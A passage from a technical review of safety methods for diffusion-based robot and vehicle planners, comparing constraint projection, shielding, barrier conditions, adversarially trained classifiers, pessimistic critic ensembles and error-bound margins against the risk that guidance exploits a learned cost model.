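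Under the theorem, a trajectory that moves away from the data manifold in one step can still return in the next. A robot can also follow some trajectories off the manifold, since it can make movements that nobody recorded. Methods such as LoMAP, which pulls each guided plan back toward similar recordings, counteract the drift directly.

Yang and colleagues couldn't check the condition exactly, so they compared the size of SafeDiffuser's corrections with the size of the score. The correction was larger at least once in each of the 100 maze episodes. The median ratio was 78.7 and the highest was above 4,000. The corrections therefore often outweighed the diffusion model's score, but the ratios don't measure how far the corrections pushed plans off the manifold, because they include the part of each correction that runs along it.

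A second theorem supports splitting a plan into short stretches. If the M stretches are independent and each one deviates like a random walk with fixed ends, the probability that any of them strays beyond the route's safety margin δ is at most

2M · exp(−2Mδ² / (σ²H)),

where H is the plan's length and σ² measures how much the motion varies per timestep. If δ² / (σ²H) is 0.25, the bound is about 6% for 12 stretches and 0.03% for 24. It covers only errors in generating the plan, so a robot that drifts away from a well-generated plan can still collide.

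### Walking and hopping under a low roof

Yang and colleagues ran two locomotion tasks in which simulated robots walked or hopped under a height limit and replanned after every action. The table gives averages over 50 episodes. The task score is based on what the robot actually did, while the margin again describes its plans.

| Planner | Walking: score | Walking: margin | Hopping: score | Hopping: margin |
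|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.349 | −7.405 | 0.444 | −1.597 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.332 | 0.0 | 0.442 | 0.0 |
| G2SD | 0.497 | 1.269 | 0.528 | 0.715 |

SafeDiffuser scored almost as well as the unguided planner here, so its corrections don't always ruin a plan. Constant replanning may have helped, because the robot never followed a distorted plan for long. These results provide little information about safety during execution, since the study doesn't report how often the robots broke the height limit. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) counts violations for hopping and swimming robots both in the plans and during execution. It leaves SafeDiffuser out of the execution count on the grounds that the method applies only to planning.

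Another test by Yang and colleagues shows that a planned margin can be misleading. They replaced the diffusion model in G2SD with straight lines between the chosen states and lowered the roof. The walking robot's margin rose from 0.30 to 0.45, but its score dropped from 0.50 to about zero. The hopping robot's margin rose from 0.13 to 0.46, and its score also fell to almost zero. Smoother curves did hardly any better. The plans cleared the roof easily, but they described movements that don't make a robot walk or hop.

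### Simulating the vehicle before accepting a plan

Some researchers who favor hard constraints respond by applying them to a simulated drive. Kim and colleagues' planner, Safe MPD, has no learned prior. It draws random sequences of commands, such as speeds and steering angles, and simulates each one with a model of the vehicle, so every candidate is a movement that the modeled vehicle can make. A procedure called shielding then checks the commands in order. For each command, the planner

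1. simulates the vehicle's next state;
2. simulates a backup maneuver from that state, usually braking to a stop;
3. accepts the command if the whole maneuver is safe and ends with the vehicle able to stay safe indefinitely;
4. otherwise discards the rest of the sequence and uses the backup maneuver that it approved one step earlier.

The backup catches dangers that a collision check would miss. A truck moving at 2 meters per second that can brake at no more than 1 meter per second squared needs 2 meters to stop. If a command would leave the truck 1.5 meters from a wall at that speed, shielding rejects it, because the truck would not have hit anything yet but could no longer brake in time.

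At each of 100 denoising steps, Safe MPD shields 20,000 candidates and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower costs. Because an average of safe candidates may be unsafe, it also shields the final plan. Kim and colleagues prove that a vehicle will stay safe forever if it starts in a state where it can remain safe. They tested the planner on automated parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 trials per vehicle. The table shows how often each method caused a collision or let a trailer fold too far toward its tractor.

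| Vehicle | Large penalty for unsafe states | Gradient guidance | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Tractor-trailer | 36% | 43% | 0% |
| Tractor-trailer with limited acceleration | 19% | 20% | 0% |

With shielding, the vehicles parked successfully in 100%, 100% and 98% of trials, and planning took 0.3 to 1.6 seconds. Projection that respected the vehicle's dynamics was also safe for the car, but it took 33 minutes per plan with only 6 obstacles. For the tractor-trailers, it reached the one-hour time limit in every trial.

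The proof assumes that a vehicle that is safe at two consecutive timesteps is also safe in between. This assumption fails in the two-position example at the start of this section. It is more reasonable for a slow vehicle that is checked often, but these checks were 0.25 seconds apart, and a vehicle moving at 2 meters per second travels half a meter in that time. The trials also used the same vehicle models for planning and testing, so they don't show what happens when the model is wrong. Kim and colleagues report that a separate controller reliably followed the plans in a truck navigation system, but they leave tests on real vehicles to future work.

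### Barriers over driving time

*PC-Diffuser* applies its barrier condition from one moment of the drive to the next, not from one denoising step to the next as SafeDiffuser does. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished plan and simulates a car whose controller tries to follow it. If the simulated car would get too close to another vehicle, the planner slows it without changing the steering. The planner then adds noise to the corrected drive and continues denoising, so the diffusion model can adapt the rest of the plan.

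For a car heading straight toward a stationary vehicle, the condition is

v ≤ k · h,

where v is the car's speed, h is the gap between the vehicles beyond a required minimum, and k is a constant. With k = 0.5 per second, the car may drive at 3 meters per second when h is 6 meters and at 1 meter per second when h is 2 meters. At h = 0 it has to stop.

*PC-Diffuser* includes a proof that some allowed speed always exists, because the car can stop. The proof treats speed as if the planner could set it directly, so it ignores braking distance, while Safe MPD's backup maneuver accounts for it. The proof's formula for how the gap changes also includes only the car's own motion, so the proof doesn't rule out another vehicle driving into the stopped car.

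The main test used the 68 nuPlan scenarios in which the unguided planner always collided. The other vehicles reacted to the car as it drove. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines collisions with progress, comfort and obeying the speed limit.

| Method | Collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner alone | 100% | 0.00 |
| SafeDiffuser's three variants | 79% to 89% | 0.07 to 0.15 |
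| MPC-CBF | 79% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10% | 0.59 |

Collisions rose to 17% when *PC-Diffuser* corrected only the final plan instead of every denoising step, and to 21% when it kept the barrier condition but replaced the simulated car with a purely geometric correction. Simulating the car matters, but it can't explain most of the advantage over SafeDiffuser. MPC-CBF, an optimizer that plans several moments ahead, has both a vehicle model and barrier constraints but still collided in 79% of scenarios. In one example, it avoided the oncoming cars by swerving into their lane. The plan was drivable and met its constraint, but the constraint didn't account for lanes. Changing only the car's speed avoids this problem as long as the original path is sensible.

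On two broader sets of scenarios, *PC-Diffuser* raised the average driving score, from 0.83 to 0.88 on one and from 0.69 to 0.78 on the other, so it didn't become safer just by refusing to drive. But it took five times as long to plan as the original planner and produced only two plans per second. The paper attributes the remaining collisions to simulated drivers who sometimes converge on the car from all sides.

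### From one safe plan to a safe run

A robot that replans can lose time or space by switching between plans, even when each plan is safe. For example, it may start to pass an obstacle on the left, then switch to a plan that passes on the right. *P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026) addresses this by keeping a group of candidate plans from one timestep to the next. After each action, the planner shifts the plans forward by one step, adds noise and denoises them again, favoring those that break the constraints least.

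One test used a simulated robot arm in a narrow corridor with four forbidden regions. When the planner drew 16 new plans at every timestep, the arm reached its goal without a violation in 35% of trials. When it carried 16 plans over from one timestep to the next, the success rate was 99%. Carrying over a single plan gave 6%, because the planner had no alternative when that plan went wrong. Keeping good plans matters most when they are rare. If only 1% of plans take the safe route, a planner has to draw 69 new ones to have an even chance of finding it again.

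*MA-SafeDiffuser* adds a final check just before the robot moves. It takes the first step of the plan, limits its length, and finds the closest step that satisfies the barrier condition at the robot's current position. The paper calls this filter essential for keeping the robot's actual commands safe. In the two-position example, the robot would be at (−1, 0) with a plan to move 2 units to the right. At the edge of the disc, the barrier condition forbids any inward movement, so the closest allowed step is to stay still. The robot stays out of the disc but never gets past it. *MA-SafeDiffuser* warns of such deadlocks and suggests giving the robot intermediate goals that lead it around the disc.

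### Exploitation or an incomplete specification

Whether these failures count as exploitation depends on what would happen if the robot followed its plan exactly. In the two-position example, it would cross the disc, so a check of positions alone is a faulty cost model, even though it wasn't trained. Projection reduces the violations counted by this check from two to zero while the path stays just as dangerous, which is exploitation in the strict sense. If the plan instead went around the disc in a single timestep, following it exactly would be safe, but the robot couldn't move fast enough to do so. That failure comes from an incomplete specification, because the constraint describes the disc correctly but omits the robot's speed limit.

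SafeDiffuser's failures in the maze probably include both kinds, but most seem to come from incomplete specification. Wall collisions outnumbered entries into the unsafe region, and the constraint covered only that region. Researchers could separate the two kinds by checking the whole planned path for collisions before the robot moves. A collision on the planned path would suggest a faulty check, while one that happens only during execution would suggest that the robot couldn't follow the plan.

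The value of a guarantee about a plan depends on how closely the robot can follow the plan. If the whole planned path stays at least m away from every hazard and the robot never strays more than e from the path, the run is safe whenever m is greater than e. SafeDiffuser's margin of 0.010 in the maze would have required almost perfect tracking. But e also depends on the plan, as the straight-line plans for walking robots show, so a wider margin doesn't help if it requires movements the robot can't make. Römer and colleagues doubled their robot arm's success rate by first measuring their model's errors and then setting the margin to match.

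## Whether a cost model can be made hard to exploit

Following a plan accurately doesn't protect a robot if the cost model has given a dangerous plan a low score. Researchers have proposed several ways to make these scores more reliable, but have tested most of them on images or on policies that choose one action at a time, so the evidence about planners is indirect.

### Training on attacked samples

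As Sahu and colleagues' ripples showed, an accurate classifier can still have the wrong gradients. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, address this with adversarial training. For each training image, they

1. add a random amount of noise;
2. follow the classifier's gradient away from the correct label for up to seven small steps, stopping as soon as the classifier is wrong;
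3. train the classifier to give the altered image its original label.

The altered image stays within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the noisy one, measured over pixel values. Because the attack follows the gradient, a false gradient now leads to wrong predictions during training, and the training corrects them.

Kawar and colleagues guided an ImageNet model with this classifier and with an earlier one trained only on noisy images. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

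| Measure | No guidance | Noise-trained classifier | Noise- and attack-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

They also showed people 200 pairs of images, one from each classifier. More people preferred the attack-trained classifier's image in 61.5% of the pairs, and the other image in 31.5%. This is better evidence than FID because it doesn't depend on a neural network. However, each classifier ran at its own best guidance scale, 1 for the attack-trained classifier and 0.5 for the other. The higher scale may explain some of the gain in precision and the loss in recall.

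Adversarial training is harder to apply to trajectories than to images. A picture of a hen still shows a hen after a change of 0.5 spread over the whole image, so its label remains correct. But a plan that passes 30 centimeters from a shelf may hit it after a shift of half a meter. Training the cost model to score both plans as safe would introduce a new error, so engineers would have to keep the attacks small or use a simulator to recompute the cost of each attacked plan.

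Even then, the protection is reliable only near the training data. In the earlier 300-step example, guidance moved the plan a total distance of 0.49 times the guidance scale, or 2.45 at a scale of 5. So training with an attack limit of 0.5 covers guidance scales only up to about 1. The benefit may extend beyond the attack limit, since Kawar and colleagues' classifier still produced recognizable features of the target class when its gradient could move an image by up to 100. But adversarial training cannot make up for a hazard that is missing from the labels.

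### Stabilizing the gradients of an ordinary classifier

Engineers may have to use a classifier that somebody else trained on clean samples. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on small, clean images, each showing one of four sports balls on a white background. It was right 99.2% of the time on clean images but only 26.7% on noisy ones, barely better than guessing among the four balls.

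They then used each classifier to guide a diffusion model toward one kind of ball. They tried two ways of stabilizing the gradients: applying the classifier to the one-step estimate of the clean image, and using Adam, a standard optimizer that averages and rescales gradients over successive steps. Each cell shows how many of 64 images the guiding classifier labeled as the target, with FID in parentheses.

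| Stabilization | Clean-trained classifier | Noise-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.63% (126.5) | 96.88% (26.6) |
| One-step estimate | 39.06% (103.3) | 81.25% (38.1) |
| Adam | 15.63% (127.5) | 92.19% (26.6) |
| Both | 85.94% (24.3) | 78.13% (34.5) |

The 15.63% result shows ineffective guidance rather than exploitation, because even the guiding classifier recognized the target in only 10 of 64 images, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. Its gradients at successive steps were nearly at right angles to each other, as random directions would be, so they did not steer the images in a consistent direction.

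The improvement to 85.94% may be overstated, because the classifier that guided the images also scored them. The figure therefore corresponds to a planner's predicted cost. FID gives some independent support, because it compares the generated images with training images of the target ball, but 64 images are very few for that measure.

A larger follow-up, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), combined the one-step estimate with a moving average of the gradients:

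vₙ = 0.99 · vₙ₊₁ + 0.01 · gₙ,

where gₙ is the new gradient and vₙ₊₁ is the average from the previous denoising step. On a version of the task with three kinds of ball, the share of images classified as the target rose from 29.6% without guidance to 91.1%. FID against images of the target ball fell from 155.2 to 18.5. These figures come from about 50,000 images.

On high-resolution faces, the guiding classifier labeled more than 99% of the guided images as female, the target class. FID against real images of that class improved by 7.5 points, so some of the change was probably genuine. But the study also notes that some male faces were only slightly altered, toward what the classifier treats as female features. Exploitation would look like a large change in the classifier's output after a small change in the image. Checking the images with a separate classifier could have settled whether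 this happened.

The moving average reduces erratic errors but barely reduces consistent ones. If the errors at successive steps are independent, averaging shrinks them to about 7% of their original size. A false slope that stays the same throughout sampling still has about 98% of its size after 400 steps. The random augmentation that Shen and colleagues use is similarly limited because it cancels only patterns that change when the image is shifted or recolored. Stabilization could even make exploitation easier, because a planner can follow a consistent false slope more reliably once erratic gradients no longer obscure it.

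### Pessimism where critics disagree

Another defense raises the predicted cost wherever the prediction is uncertain. Engineers train several critics (networks that predict future cost or reward) on the same recordings but from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree on familiar trajectories, where the data determine the answer, and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. A pessimistic planner then uses the highest predicted cost, or the mean plus a multiple ρ of the standard deviation.

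The following numbers are invented, with ρ set to 1.

| Plan | Four predictions | Mean | Mean + standard deviation | Highest | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar detour | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar shortcut | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.46 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Shortcut with a shared error | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 3 |

The unfamiliar shortcut's mean cost is 0.3 lower than the detour's, so exact steering would favor the shortcut more as the guidance scale rose. With the penalty, its cost is 0.39 higher than the detour's, and stronger steering makes it rarer. But pessimism barely helps with the last shortcut, because all four critics are wrong about it in the same way.

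Averaging critics can also weaken false slopes. In the 300-step example, false slopes lowered the predicted cost by 1.2 at a scale of 5. Averaging ten critics would shrink that reduction to about 0.12 if their false slopes were independent, but would leave it at 1.2 if they were identical. Critics trained on the same recordings probably share many errors, so the real benefit should lie between these two cases.

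Pessimism therefore works best against unfamiliar plans, which the prior already makes less likely. It works less well when guidance exploits the cost model's error about an ordinary movement, such as driving closer to a shelf, because every critic may have learned the same mistake from the data.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which doesn't use diffusion, uses the highest of four cost critics' predictions. It describes this as a heuristic that makes underestimating cost less likely, so the method offers no guarantee.

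*Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) combines pessimistic critics with a diffusion policy, which generates the next action by denoising. The method trains ten critics to predict reward, using targets that subtract ρ standard deviations from the mean. The critics evaluate only finished actions, so the method values a noisy action by averaging the critics' values over several finished actions that the noisy action could become. This average still differs from the exact guidance term.

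On four AntMaze tasks, the method scored 84.3 on average, compared with 68.9 for the most similar earlier method. The two methods differ in how they handle noisy actions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of pessimism. Selim and colleagues set ρ between 0.8 and 1.3 on the AntMaze tasks, but on 10 of their 19 tasks they set it to zero, which removes the penalty. In a separate test on three tasks, moderate values of ρ worked best.

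They also found that very strong guidance made learning worse, and suggest that it pushes the policy toward actions whose predicted values are unreliable. That would be consistent with exploitation. But they measured only returns and task success, so the results don't show whether predicted values rose as true values fell. The results also don't show whether pessimism prevents unsafe behavior, because the study reports no safety costs.

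Several methods apply pessimism in other ways:

- *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a lower bound on value to select reliable actions for training, and improved an existing diffusion policy on standard tasks.
- *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward at each timestep of a trajectory predicted by a diffusion model. It avoids training a whole set of diffusion models, which would be expensive.
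- *Beyond Penalization* (2026) adds noise to an action, removes it in one step and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the action is unfamiliar. It penalizes only unfamiliar actions whose predicted consequences look bad.

Pessimism rejects safe new behavior along with dangerous behavior, a drawback that *Beyond Penalization* addresses with a selective penalty. But the method has to predict the consequences of unfamiliar actions, and errors in those predictions could let dangerous actions through.

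### Turning an error bound into a margin

If engineers knew the largest possible error of a cost model, they could simply demand a lower score. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, make this precise for a diffusion policy. Their safety critic Q predicts the worst constraint violation that will follow an action, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. A value of 0 or less means the robot can stay safe. Write Q* for the true value and suppose that

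|Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| ≤ ε

for every state s and action a that the policy checks. If the policy accepts an action only when Q ≤ −ε, then Q* is at most −ε + ε = 0, so the action is safe.

One of their tasks requires a simulated drone to stay between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5 meters. Suppose the critic can be wrong by 0.3 meters. A predicted violation of −0.2, or 20 centimeters of clearance, isn't enough, because the true value could be +0.1. A 0.3-meter margin would restrict the drone to a band at most 40 centimeters high. If the critic could be wrong by more than half a meter, the margin would exclude every altitude, since even the middle of the allowed range has only half a meter of clearance.

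The proof assumes the bound ε without establishing it, and the experiments set the margin to zero, so they test the learned critic without this protection. But Li and colleagues do measure something close to this article's central question. They record which starting states each method's critic classifies as safe, run the policy, and count how often it breaks a constraint anyway, which they call the false-safe rate.

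The method had the lowest false-safe rate on two of three control tasks, which involved a quadcopter and a simulated F-16. On the third, an altitude task, a competing method had a lower rate and classified more states as safe. On two speed-limit tasks, the method exceeded the limit for an average of 0.5 and 0.0 timesteps per episode, within the budget of 25.

These policies learn while acting in a simulator. If the critic wrongly rates a dangerous action as safe, the policy takes it and the violation becomes new training data. A planner trained only on fixed recordings doesn't get this corrective feedback.

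### Correcting a critic's average error

An engineer who doesn't know the largest error may still be able to measure the average one. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, do this for policies that don't use diffusion. During training, their method searches near each proposed action for one with a lower predicted cost violation, then moves the policy toward it. Before judging the candidates, it calculates

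offset = average predicted cost − average cost actually incurred,

and subtracts this offset from every prediction. If the critic predicts an average cost of 18 and the recent episodes cost 23, the offset is −5. A predicted cost of 22 becomes 27, which is above the default limit of 25.

On eight simulated tasks, one version of the method had average costs between 0 and 14.4. The standard method it extends exceeded the limit on four of them. The experiments don't include a version without the offset, so they can't show how much the offset contributed. Liu and colleagues call the offset a centering heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time.

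Correcting a cost model's average error can't remove the errors that matter most for exploitation. Suppose the model overestimates the cost of 99 plans by 0.1 each and underestimates the cost of one dangerous plan by 9.9. The average error is zero, so the correction changes nothing, and the planner can still find the dangerous plan.

### Why error bounds are hard to obtain

A margin requires a bound that holds for every trajectory the planner might consider, and steering changes which trajectories those are. In the earlier worked example, one unsteered trajectory in a million was false-safe, so a test set of 10,000 recorded trajectories would have only about a 1% chance of including one. Yet at a guidance scale of 30, 97% of the plans were false-safe.

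Engineers could try to extend a bound outward from the recordings. If the predicted cost changes by at most L per unit of distance and the true cost by at most M, then the error at distance r from a recorded trajectory is at most

ε₀ + (L + M) · r,

where ε₀ is the largest error on the recordings themselves. With L = M = 0.5 and no error on the recordings, a plan 2.45 units away could be misjudged by 2.45. That is too much when the planner accepts plans with a predicted cost below 1. The bound also fails if the true cost jumps, as a collision cost does at the edge of an obstacle.

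Testing the steered plans themselves is more informative, but it requires their true costs, which recordings of other trajectories don't provide. A simulator can supply those costs if it models the relevant hazards correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when a bound on a learned safety critic holds, even for policies that keep collecting data.

### How much robustness is enough

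One objection to all these defenses is that any fixed cost model will fail if the planner searches hard enough. The ratio formula supports this, since any scoring advantage D for false-safe trajectories outweighs their rarity at a high enough guidance scale. A defense that shrinks D raises the guidance scale at which the cost model fails, but does not prevent the failure.

But engineers choose the scale. Suppose they want at most one false-safe plan for every 100 truly safe ones. In the worked example, truly safe trajectories were 100,000 times as common as false-safe ones before steering. The ratio can therefore worsen by at most a factor of 1,000, so λD can be at most log 1,000, or 6.9. This means the cost model can underrate dangerous plans relative to safe ones by at most 0.69 at a scale of 10, or 0.35 at a scale of 20.

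Engineers who don't know D can use a more cautious bound. If predicted costs lie between 0 and B, exact steering multiplies the probability of any set of trajectories by at most exp(λB). Engineers could therefore generate unsteered plans, check each one in a simulator and count the false-safe ones. The table shows how many plans they would have to test, with no false-safe plans among them, to be 95% confident that at most 1% of steered plans are false-safe when B = 1.

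| Guidance scale | Largest possible increase | Unsteered plans to test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 times | about 2,200 |
| 5 | 148 times | about 45,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | about 6.6 million |
| 20 | 485 million times | about 146 billion |

The reply is therefore sound at low scales, where the required tests are practical. At high scales, engineers would need to know much more about the cost model's errors than they can learn from random testing.

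Low scales aren't always enough, however. The earlier case where safe behavior made up only 0.01% of the prior needs strong steering. But safe behavior in that case was only 100 times as common as false-safe behavior before steering, so any positive D would break the target ratio.

The calculations also assume exact sampling, so they leave out two effects that push plans further toward low predicted cost: overshoot, which reward damping only partly corrects, and picking the lowest-cost plan from many steered ones.

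Engineers could also retrain the cost model by simulating the steered plans and adding those it wrongly rated safe to the training data, with their true costs. Each round would correct some of the errors exposed by steering. But it would also change the model's gradients, which might lead to new errors, so engineers would have to test the retrained model on newly steered plans.
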